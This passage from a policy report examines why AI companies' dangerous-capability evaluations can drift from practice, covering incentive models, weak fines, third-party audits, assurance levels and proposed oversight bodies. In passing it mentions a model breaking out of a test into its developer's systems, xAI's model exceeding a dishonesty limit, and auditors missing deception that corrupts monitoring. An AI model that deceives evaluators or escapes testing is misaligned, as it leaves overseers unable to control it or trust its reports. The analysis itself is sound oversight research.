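where *α* and *β* measure how much auditability and monitoring each help. If the customer buys, the vendor's payoff is

*B* − *k*ₜ*t*²/2 − *k*ₑ*e*²/2 − *λF*(*θ* − *e*)(*p* + *Δ*).

Here *B* is the benefit of the sale, the two *k* terms set the costs of auditability and mitigation, *λF* is the size of the penalty, and *Δ* is the extra exposure from audits the vendor doesn't control.

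Customers buy only if auditability reaches a fixed minimum. Above that minimum, more auditability costs the vendor money, makes a penalty more likely and brings no extra sales, so the vendor stops exactly there. It then chooses

*e* = (*λF*/*k*ₑ)(*H* + *Δ*),

up to the point where no risk remains. *H* combines the chance of detection with a further benefit to the vendor, which is that customers monitor a safer product less. When this level of mitigation is below what would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance. The vendor meets the visible requirement in full and does too little of the work that the requirement was supposed to represent.

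The cost of changing suppliers, *s*, makes this worse. A customer that has built its business around one model can't easily leave or demand compensation, so it gains less from evidence of a problem and monitors less. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the initial risk is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2, and the penalty and other cost and sensitivity parameters are set to 1.

| Setting | Auditability | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
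|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to switch (*s* = 9), no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch (*s* = 1), no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch (*s* = 1), strong independent audit (*Δ* = 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor is equally auditable in every row, so someone who checked only whether it met the requirement could not tell the most dangerous setting from the safest.

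Dangerous capabilities are a harder case than the example because most victims of a biological weapon would not be the AI company's customers. If customers bear none of the harm, they have no reason to monitor for it. In that case, without an independent audit, the formula gives mitigation of 0.18 and a 42% chance of harm, no matter how easily customers can switch.

Burnat and Davidson used illustrative numbers, not ones calibrated to real companies. They also assumed a single vendor, a single period and a level of risk that everyone knows, and left out reputation. For AI companies, the most doubtful assumption is that auditability above the minimum earns nothing. Anthropic publishes hundreds of details that no customer demands, including some that embarrass it, so it must have a motive that the model omits, either reputation or conviction. The model is more convincing when outsiders can't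 tell that information is missing, such as the number of attempts behind a score.

### A fine worth 26 minutes of revenue

California's SB 53 allows a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes, since a year has 525,600 minutes and

525,600 × $1 million / $20 billion ≈ 26.

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in enough to cover the fine in less than 11 minutes. Even a company with $500 million, the revenue at which the law's main duties begin, would do so in about 17.5 hours. A fixed fine therefore deters a company less as it grows, even though larger companies may have more capable models.

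The chance of being fined also matters. Suppose proper elicitation for one model costs $3 million, and a company that skips it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, so the company would save $2.9 million on average by breaking its promise. Several violations could multiply the fine, and bad publicity or lost customers could cost far more. But if companies keep their promises mostly to avoid bad publicity and lost customers, the law helps mainly by exposing violations, which it can do only when an outsider is able to detect them.

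### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide much of its content. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law sets no minimum standard for the promises in a framework. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing an updated policy.

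Such a law can penalize companies for making precise commitments. A breach of a numerical limit like xAI's is easy to identify, but a company that promised only "appropriate measures" could release the same model with much less risk of a fine.

More promises also mean more chances to break one. If each specific promise has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, perhaps because a test runs late, a company with ten promises has a 40% chance of breaking at least one, and a company with 40 has an 87% chance. A lawyer who wants to protect the company will recommend fewer promises or softer wording, even if everyone intends to do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal compliance documents from their more ambitious voluntary policies, which fits this reasoning.

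The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for a related process in American employment law, in which the organizations governed by the law helped shape its meaning. Civil rights laws banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked.

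Legislators have often copied AI companies' practices directly into law instead of leaving judges to adopt them later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, and finds that the most demanding American bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. CSIS attributes much of the similarity among the nine to the fact that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups gave advice in California, New York and Brussels.

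The people who designed safety frameworks partly intended them to lead to regulation. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would test practices that governments could later require. He found that policymakers cared a great deal about what companies could do without slowing down, and were much more willing to require what companies already did. Good practices can spread this way. But a company considering an expensive new test also has to allow for the chance that it will become compulsory. That could be a reason to adopt the test if rivals would struggle to comply, or to avoid it if the company wants to stay flexible.

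Three of the rules in the CSIS comparison create quite different incentives.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Protection for whistleblowers | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Yes | Usually 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional, with the same duty to disclose | Removed before the final version | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
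| European Union's code of practice | Required, with two exceptions | Basic measures, alongside a separate EU law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Lawmakers considered requiring outside evaluation in both American laws, then removed the requirement. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have barred companies from deploying high-risk models. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised this ban as a way to hold companies to a real standard, but the final text omits it. A company that publishes its framework and truthfully reports that it used no outside evaluator can therefore comply without producing any independent evidence.

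The European code requires more, but it lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception rewards companies for describing upgrades as minor, and the second gives them little reason to help more evaluators qualify. One advantage is that the European Union's AI Office can request documents and evaluate models itself. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, using these powers would raise *Δ*, while another document written by the company would mostly raise *t*.

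### When policymakers want only a ceremony

Decoupling theorists usually assume that people who impose a rule want organizations to follow it. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that rule-makers sometimes expect only a show of compliance. The same instruction to perform well on a measure could come from someone who believes in the measure, someone who doesn't care how staff respond, someone who doubts it but still demands full compliance, or someone who doubts it and silently hopes staff will let it affect their real work as little as possible.

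Their main case is a development charity, which they call TDO. Its head office in Britain began counting how many people its projects reached. The office in Asia took the new measure seriously and moved towards projects that produced high counts. It built more toilets, for example, but there was hardly any evidence that local health improved. The director in Britain who had introduced the count told the researchers that he had only wanted to show supporters the scale of the charity's work. He was frustrated that some staff had come to treat the count as the most important thing.

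The director had authority over a charity, so the case doesn't show what legislators want from AI companies. Ramoglou and colleagues also limited their argument to auditing and measurement, and excluded rules that express an ethical commitment. Dangerous-capability evaluations fit both categories in part, because they produce measurements but exist to prevent mass harm. If a lawmaker privately expected them to be only ceremonial, the public would be relying on protection that the lawmaker never intended to provide.

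Ramoglou and colleagues suggest looking at sanctions for evidence of serious intent. SB 53 does include fines, but they are small. The history of the bills also points more to political compromise than to a shared pretence. Legislators proposed compulsory audits and limits on deployment, but settled for disclosure after industry opposed them. Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation in its law. A lawmaker who loses such a fight may still prefer a weak law to none, and may then have little reason to draw attention to its weakness.

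### The case for flexible rules

Some lawmakers accept loose rules because they think strict ones would be a mistake. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation, without freezing a technology that is still changing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, said that its fixed threshold for which models it covered could become obsolete, because it might catch routine systems while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities more efficiently. State legislators then moved towards transparency and away from liability.

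Karnofsky similarly argues that a company's rigid promise is useful if the company predicts the future well, but otherwise diverts scarce staff from more important work. People who think a rule is unreasonable may also try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* suggests that more rules could reduce an organization's control over its AI systems. When compliance, legal, security and ethics departments are each responsible for part of the problem, it may be unclear who has the authority to stop a release. This is a theory, and the paper has no data on how often it happens.

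These arguments support letting evaluators choose and replace their methods. They are much weaker as a defence of vague reporting, because a company can record which model it tested and how many attempts it allowed, whatever method it used. Karnofsky concedes that his preferred policy does not force a company to produce a good Risk Report. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and so create pressure to improve them. Such comparisons work only if the reports contain enough detail for outsiders to judge how carefully each company did the work, not just how carefully it wrote the report.

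### What staff risk by talking

Employees know much more about the tests than outsiders do, but they have more to lose by discussing them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

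The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

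An outsider can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Parts of both accounts may be true, since an employee could share information improperly while trying to improve safety. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for further work the following month, which counts against the idea that it wanted to end METR's scrutiny altogether.

Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make other staff more guarded. Suppose an employee who knows that a test was badly run is about to speak to an outside evaluator. Three colleagues have lost their jobs over sensitive information, and nobody has explained publicly what was and wasn't allowed. The employee's safest choice is to answer only the question asked. The three researchers wrote in their letter that communications about their dismissal had chilled a culture of open disagreement. OpenAI may have given staff clearer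 guidance internally, which would reduce this effect.

Whistleblower laws may give little protection to an employee who talks to METR about a weak test. CSIS describes these laws as protecting employees who report dangerous or unlawful practices to government authorities, and METR is a private nonprofit.

David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He called for the kind of rigour used at a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

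Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He thought this approach guaranteed periodic failures, which were growing in scale as models became more capable. Nothing in the reporting suggests that his resignation was connected to the dismissals.

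Robinson's account is valuable because he saw how OpenAI produced the reports that outsiders rely on, but it is one person's judgment of a large company. His complaint about haste doesn't show that any published score was false. It does suggest how decoupling could arise without a plan to mislead. If a launch date leaves two days for a report, its writers can check that the numbers match the test results, but have little time to ask whether the tests were good. OpenAI's trial-and-error approach has worked on a small scale, for example when failures during internal use led it to build new tests. Robinson's objection is stronger when possible failures are harder to reverse.

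### Reasons to test honestly

Liability can make a company care about harm even if nobody checks its documents. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a cost that follows directly from harm increases mitigation regardless of how auditable the vendor is. Adding such a cost, a fifth as large as the ordinary penalty, to the most dangerous setting in their example raises mitigation from 0.23 to about 0.41 and lowers the chance of harm from 37% to about 19%.

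The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and don't require proof of fault, but victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Proving that link would be difficult for someone harmed by a pathogen if the attacker had used textbooks and other AI models as well as the company's own. Liability may also make companies less candid, because a written warning from a company's own testers could become evidence against it in court. A company might respond by making its models safer or by putting fewer warnings in writing.

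Security gives companies a more immediate reason to find out what their models can do. A model that breaks out of a test can damage its developer's systems, and a thief who steals the weights takes the company's most valuable product. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted costly extra monitoring of its models. This reason is weaker for biology, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. One would therefore expect companies to look harder for dangerous cybersecurity abilities than for biological ones, unless something else gives them equal reason to look for both.

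Reputation can motivate a company well before it faces a fine. Karnofsky and his colleagues designed the original frameworks partly around the fear of embarrassment, since a company that publicly links a protection to safe development will not want to be seen without it. This works best for difficult but achievable targets. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with producing stronger defences against jailbreaks than the company would otherwise have had, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and everyone knew the leadership had publicly promised it. The higher security targets had no such effect, because staff could not see a realistic way to meet them.

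A published report can also influence decisions after its release. When Anthropic's staff considered weakening a filter or exempting a customer, Karnofsky often heard someone point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report. This small recoupling depended on the report being specific enough for a change to contradict it.

It also depended on someone present raising the point. Staff who believe that their models could cause a catastrophe have a reason to raise it beyond any fine or contract, and many people join safety teams because they believe this. But the employees who care most about a weak test may also be the most likely to resign over it or to risk discussing it with outsiders. When they leave, the company loses the people most likely to object to the next weak test.

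## Remedies that would tie reports to practice

Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed remedies that each address a different part of the problem and leave other parts unsolved. For example, protecting staff who speak to an evaluator does not fix a test that measures the wrong ability, and a better test does not help if executives ignore the result.

| Broken link | Remedy | Gap that can remain |
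|---|---|---|
| Managers choose the cut-off after they see the score | Thresholds and decision rules fixed before testing | The cut-off may have little to do with real harm |
| Readers can't connect a claim to the runs behind it | Traceable reporting | Staff may honestly misdescribe the test conditions |
| Only the company has run the test | Independent replication | Both teams may use the same weak methods |
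| The company does not follow its framework | Compliance review | The framework may promise too little |
| Nobody knows whether the company acted on a finding | Duty to answer findings | The company may answer without fixing anything |
| Staff who know about a gap keep quiet | Protection for staff who report it | Staff may not know about the gap |

### Rules written before the test

Medical research offers some evidence that it matters when people choose their criteria. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. From 2000, researchers were asked to declare their main outcome in advance in a public registry,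 which made it harder to promote whichever outcome looked best. Better routine care may explain part of the fall, since it leaves less for a new treatment to improve.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent is a dated plan that someone outside the team holds, with a log of later changes. It would name the model version, tests, number of attempts and cut-offs, and state what the company will do after an alarming, reassuring or inconclusive result. For instance, before surveying 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to write down how many yes answers would stop it from ruling out the capability, and whether it would follow up with everyone or only with those who said yes.

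Companies don't yet do this consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. A threshold helps little unless a specific person or group is responsible for acting on it.

### Scores that others can trace and repeat

A reporting checklist such as STREAM makes omissions visible, but the company still fills it in. Dario Amodei conceded in September 2026 that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

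An outside evaluator can check a report by rerunning only some of its tests. Suppose a company ran 40 tests and misreported four. An evaluator who reruns eight at random has a 61% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the company chooses the eight, it can leave out the ones it misreported.

Evaluators can get very different results from the same model, so a different score doesn't prove that the company misreported anything. The replication therefore needs two stages. The evaluator first repeats the test with the company's harness and budget, which shows whether the report is accurate. They then repeat it with the strongest set-up they can build, which shows whether the company's elicitation was good enough. A company could pass the accuracy check and fail the elicitation check, so readers should see both results.

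The person doing the replication may also depend on the company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, calls an evaluator under contract a "second party" and reserves "third party" for an independent one. Independent researchers are more numerous and can respond quickly to new problems, but they usually see only the public product, and they may lose their accounts or face legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered them comprehensive protection, and proposed a legal safe harbour for good-faith research.

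### Reviews of whether a company followed its framework

In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company does what it promised in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it perfectly. Reviewers look for policy-practice decoupling in a compliance review and means-ends decoupling in an adequacy review.

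A compliance reviewer could easily have found that xAI's model breached the company's limit on dishonesty, because the policy gave a number and the model exceeded it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer could have asked OpenAI for a pre-release record of how it understood the disputed safeguard. But the reviewer might have passed Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, since the company had carried out an assessment. An adequacy reviewer would have asked whether 16 opinions could support the conclusion.

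Vague promises are hard to review, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into a list of specific controls. A promise to test models thoroughly before deployment might become three controls: the final test is dated before the release, a log records every elicitation method that staff tried, and a named executive signed the decision after receiving the results. The reviewer then looks for evidence of each. Whoever writes the list can weaken the original promise by choosing undemanding controls.

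Homewood and colleagues describe reviews at three levels of ambition. In the least ambitious, an accounting firm examines organization charts and published policies, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay anything for the result. They offer this as a starting point, but if it became permanent it would closely resemble the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described, because a reviewer who sees only structure can't find a gap between structure and practice. In the more ambitious versions, the reviewer also examines internal reports, staff interviews and technical records, an overall result is made public, and some releases are delayed until the company complies in key areas.

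Deeper reviews take staff time and create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by showing each reviewer only what their part of the work requires and logging which files they open. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

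### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough the auditor was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor has seen more, relied less on the company's word, and can be more confident in the conclusion. It doesn't mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are inadequate.

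| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss | Estimated feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for weeks or a few months, in several versions and with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | Already possible |
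| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems for months, with a partial view of their internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, sloppy work, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Every model and decision for years, with full access to internals and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
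| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only audits at AAL-2 and above can detect decoupling between documents and practice. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because companies can start immediately. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

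They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Expertise, access and secrecy limit these audits much more than money does.

An audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A public model may be well protected while a riskier one runs inside the company, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also change the tools, filters or underlying model after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, an audit of Gemini 3 Pro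 would have stopped covering Deep Think when Google moved the mode to a new model, and Google could not have kept citing it for another week.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. At present, a missing log leaves the reader uncertain but has no consequences for the company. If auditors counted the missing log against the company, the company would have a reason to find a safe way to share it.

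METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 came close to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and access to internal data. But METR was estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not checking whether the company had run its biology tests as described. No public evidence suggests that any developer is ready for an AAL-3 audit, which would need reliable records of how the company used all its computing power.

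Some people think the framework combines jobs that should be separate. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing evidence, such as by trying to break into a company's systems, requires different skills from judging whether the evidence as a whole supports the company's case. It also says that companies will probably supply most of the facts, and that there is little advantage in having the same organization do both jobs. Brundage and colleagues also propose a lead auditor with specialist subcontractors, which would partly separate the two jobs. They have an interest in the proposals, since several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do more of these audits if the proposals succeeded.

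### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence about auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

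The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 on the old one. Under the new system, each plant's auditor was chosen at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more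 honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group.

A simple inequality captures why repeat checks matter. An auditor gains from a false report if

*G* > *b* × *L*,

where *G* is the value of keeping the client, *b* is the chance that someone repeats the measurement and catches the falsehood, and *L* is what the auditor loses if caught. Suppose an AI auditor would lose a $600,000 contract by reporting bad news, and would lose $5 million in future work if it lost its licence. Repeat checks would have to catch more than 12% of false reports to make honesty pay. Paying from a central pool and assigning auditors at random works on the other side of the inequality, by reducing *G*.

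The trial changed all these things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its design would also need some adapting for AI. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but depends on companies for access, so the equivalent of the central pool would be access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the findings. A public body could choose the evaluator and require the company to give it access.

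Some differences are harder to overcome. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so researchers could assign auditors at random and measure the average effect. There are only a handful of leading AI companies and not many more capable evaluators, and a random draw might send a biology specialist to assess a cybersecurity problem. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney with the same instrument, but one that gets a higher score from an AI model may just have better prompts, so the difference is weak evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat's regulator could also enforce a legal limit by closing a plant, whereas most dangerous-capability thresholds come from the companies' own policies.

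The trial is therefore good evidence about how to get auditors to report their measurements truthfully, but much weaker evidence about what to do when nobody knows how to measure the danger.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a companion trial by the same four researchers, who randomly selected some Gujarat plants for more frequent inspections. Inspectors visited these plants more than twice as often as the others and cited more than twice as many for violations. The programme would have looked successful by those two counts, but the regulator was no better at finding the most extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

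### A duty to answer, and protection for staff who talk

A Belfer Center study found no traceable public response from AI companies to most of the significant outside findings. It also compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make the companies respond more consistently.

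Three of these industries have such mechanisms in the United States. When inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration find problems at a drug factory, they leave a written list, and the manufacturer normally has 15 working days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order changes, but when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and must explain a refusal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then.

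The PCAOB's rule would suit dangerous-capability findings especially well, because publishing a weakness at once could help attackers. An evaluator could send a finding to the company and a public body. The company would have a fixed period to repair the weakness or explain why it disagreed. The evaluator would then test again, and the public body would publish as much as it safely could. The burden would be modest at first. The Belfer Center study counted 179 significant findings over about three and a half years, about four a month for the whole industry, though evaluators would probably report more if companies had to respond.

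*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending technical disagreements to a skilled panel and giving the full report, including confidential evidence, to both the company and an oversight body. The public would receive a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, readers had to trust conclusions based on redacted evidence. The proposal would partly solve that problem, because a public body could see the evidence even though readers still could not.

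These arrangements also depend on staff being willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. OpenAI's disputed dismissals give employees particular reason to be careful. A law could help by protecting staff who report to a licensed auditor in the same way as staff who report to a government agency. Auditors could also choose whom to interview, give them a written list beforehand of what they are free to discuss, and meet them without a manager present. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for staff who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

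### Who would run the system

Somebody has to check that the auditors do their job. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would do permanently what the technicians in Gujarat did when they repeated measurements. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the companies they audit. The field is so small that these waits would be a burden. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined OpenAI.

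Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organization, funded by American brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the government's securities regulator. Such a body could hire experts and revise tests faster than a legislature can. But its members would pay for it, which was part of the problem in Gujarat, so its usefulness would depend heavily on how independent its supervisors were.

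FINRA both sets rules and checks whether its members follow them. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues against combining these roles in AI, because nobody outside the combined body would have the expertise to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards from outside.

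Elon Musk wanted leading developers, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release. A rival has a strong reason to look for faults, unlike an auditor who wants to keep a client. But rivals also want each other's secrets, and companies that expect to be tested in turn might quietly agree to test one another leniently.

The proposals differ most on what happens when a model fails. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a deployment. Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit embedded evaluators.

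*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people), and pacing the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, which is early enough to cover dangers that a test before release would miss. Government agencies or licensed organizations would do the mandatory testing, and the government could use a defined administrative process to stop internal training as well as commercial releases.

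Amodei also wrote that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. A reviewer could check this by comparing the date training ended with the date the research began in the company's logs. It is harder to know whether 14 days is long enough to find a problem.

A power to block releases also needs a threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would allow regulators to block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Regulators would have to translate test scores into estimates of damage or casualties, and nobody can yet do that reliably for biology. If regulators had to prove that a model exceeded the threshold, the uncertainty that weakened rule-outs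 would also make the model hard to block.

American states have acted first. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government the means to verify their claims. They conclude that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment. Illinois goes further, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains, by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could complete this audit without testing a model. The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version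 lacks this provision and that the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

The European Union already has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

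These powers address several broken links at once, since the company does not choose the inspector, cannot veto the findings and risks a serious penalty for refusing. Their main weakness is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could investigate an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission also needs staff who can elicit a model's best performance, or its inspectors will repeat the company's mistakes.

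### When the audit becomes the ritual

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can reassure people without producing much knowledge. He studied Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when auditing spread rapidly from company accounts to hospitals, universities and schools. Outsiders could rarely judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so auditors examined each organization's own systems for controlling quality, which Power called "the control of control". An auditor could therefore approve a hospital's systems without learning whether its patients got better.

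He thought such audits fail in two ways. An organization may set up a special unit to deal with the auditors and shield everyone else from them, which is decoupling. Or professionals may let the audit shape their work and start to value whatever auditors can check, which he called colonization. At an AI company, decoupling might look like a compliance team that writes excellent elicitation logs for tests nobody uses. Under colonization, evaluators might give up exploratory red teaming, which leaves untidy records, and run more fixed question sets because an auditor can repeat them.

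Power also observed that people usually respond to a failed audit by asking for more auditing, which strengthens the practice that failed. An auditor of auditors is open to this criticism because it adds another layer of checking without necessarily leading anyone to examine the model more closely.

For dangerous AI, the objection goes further. The post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the field should be very cautious, because its leading experts warn of extinction and experts still disagree about how likely that is, when the most powerful systems will arrive and how to make them safe. If nobody knows what would make a model safe, an auditor can certify only that the company followed a procedure. Politicians, investors and customers may still treat the certificate as proof of safety. A well-run audit could then do more harm than a sloppy one, because people would trust it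 more and allow development that they would otherwise have stopped.

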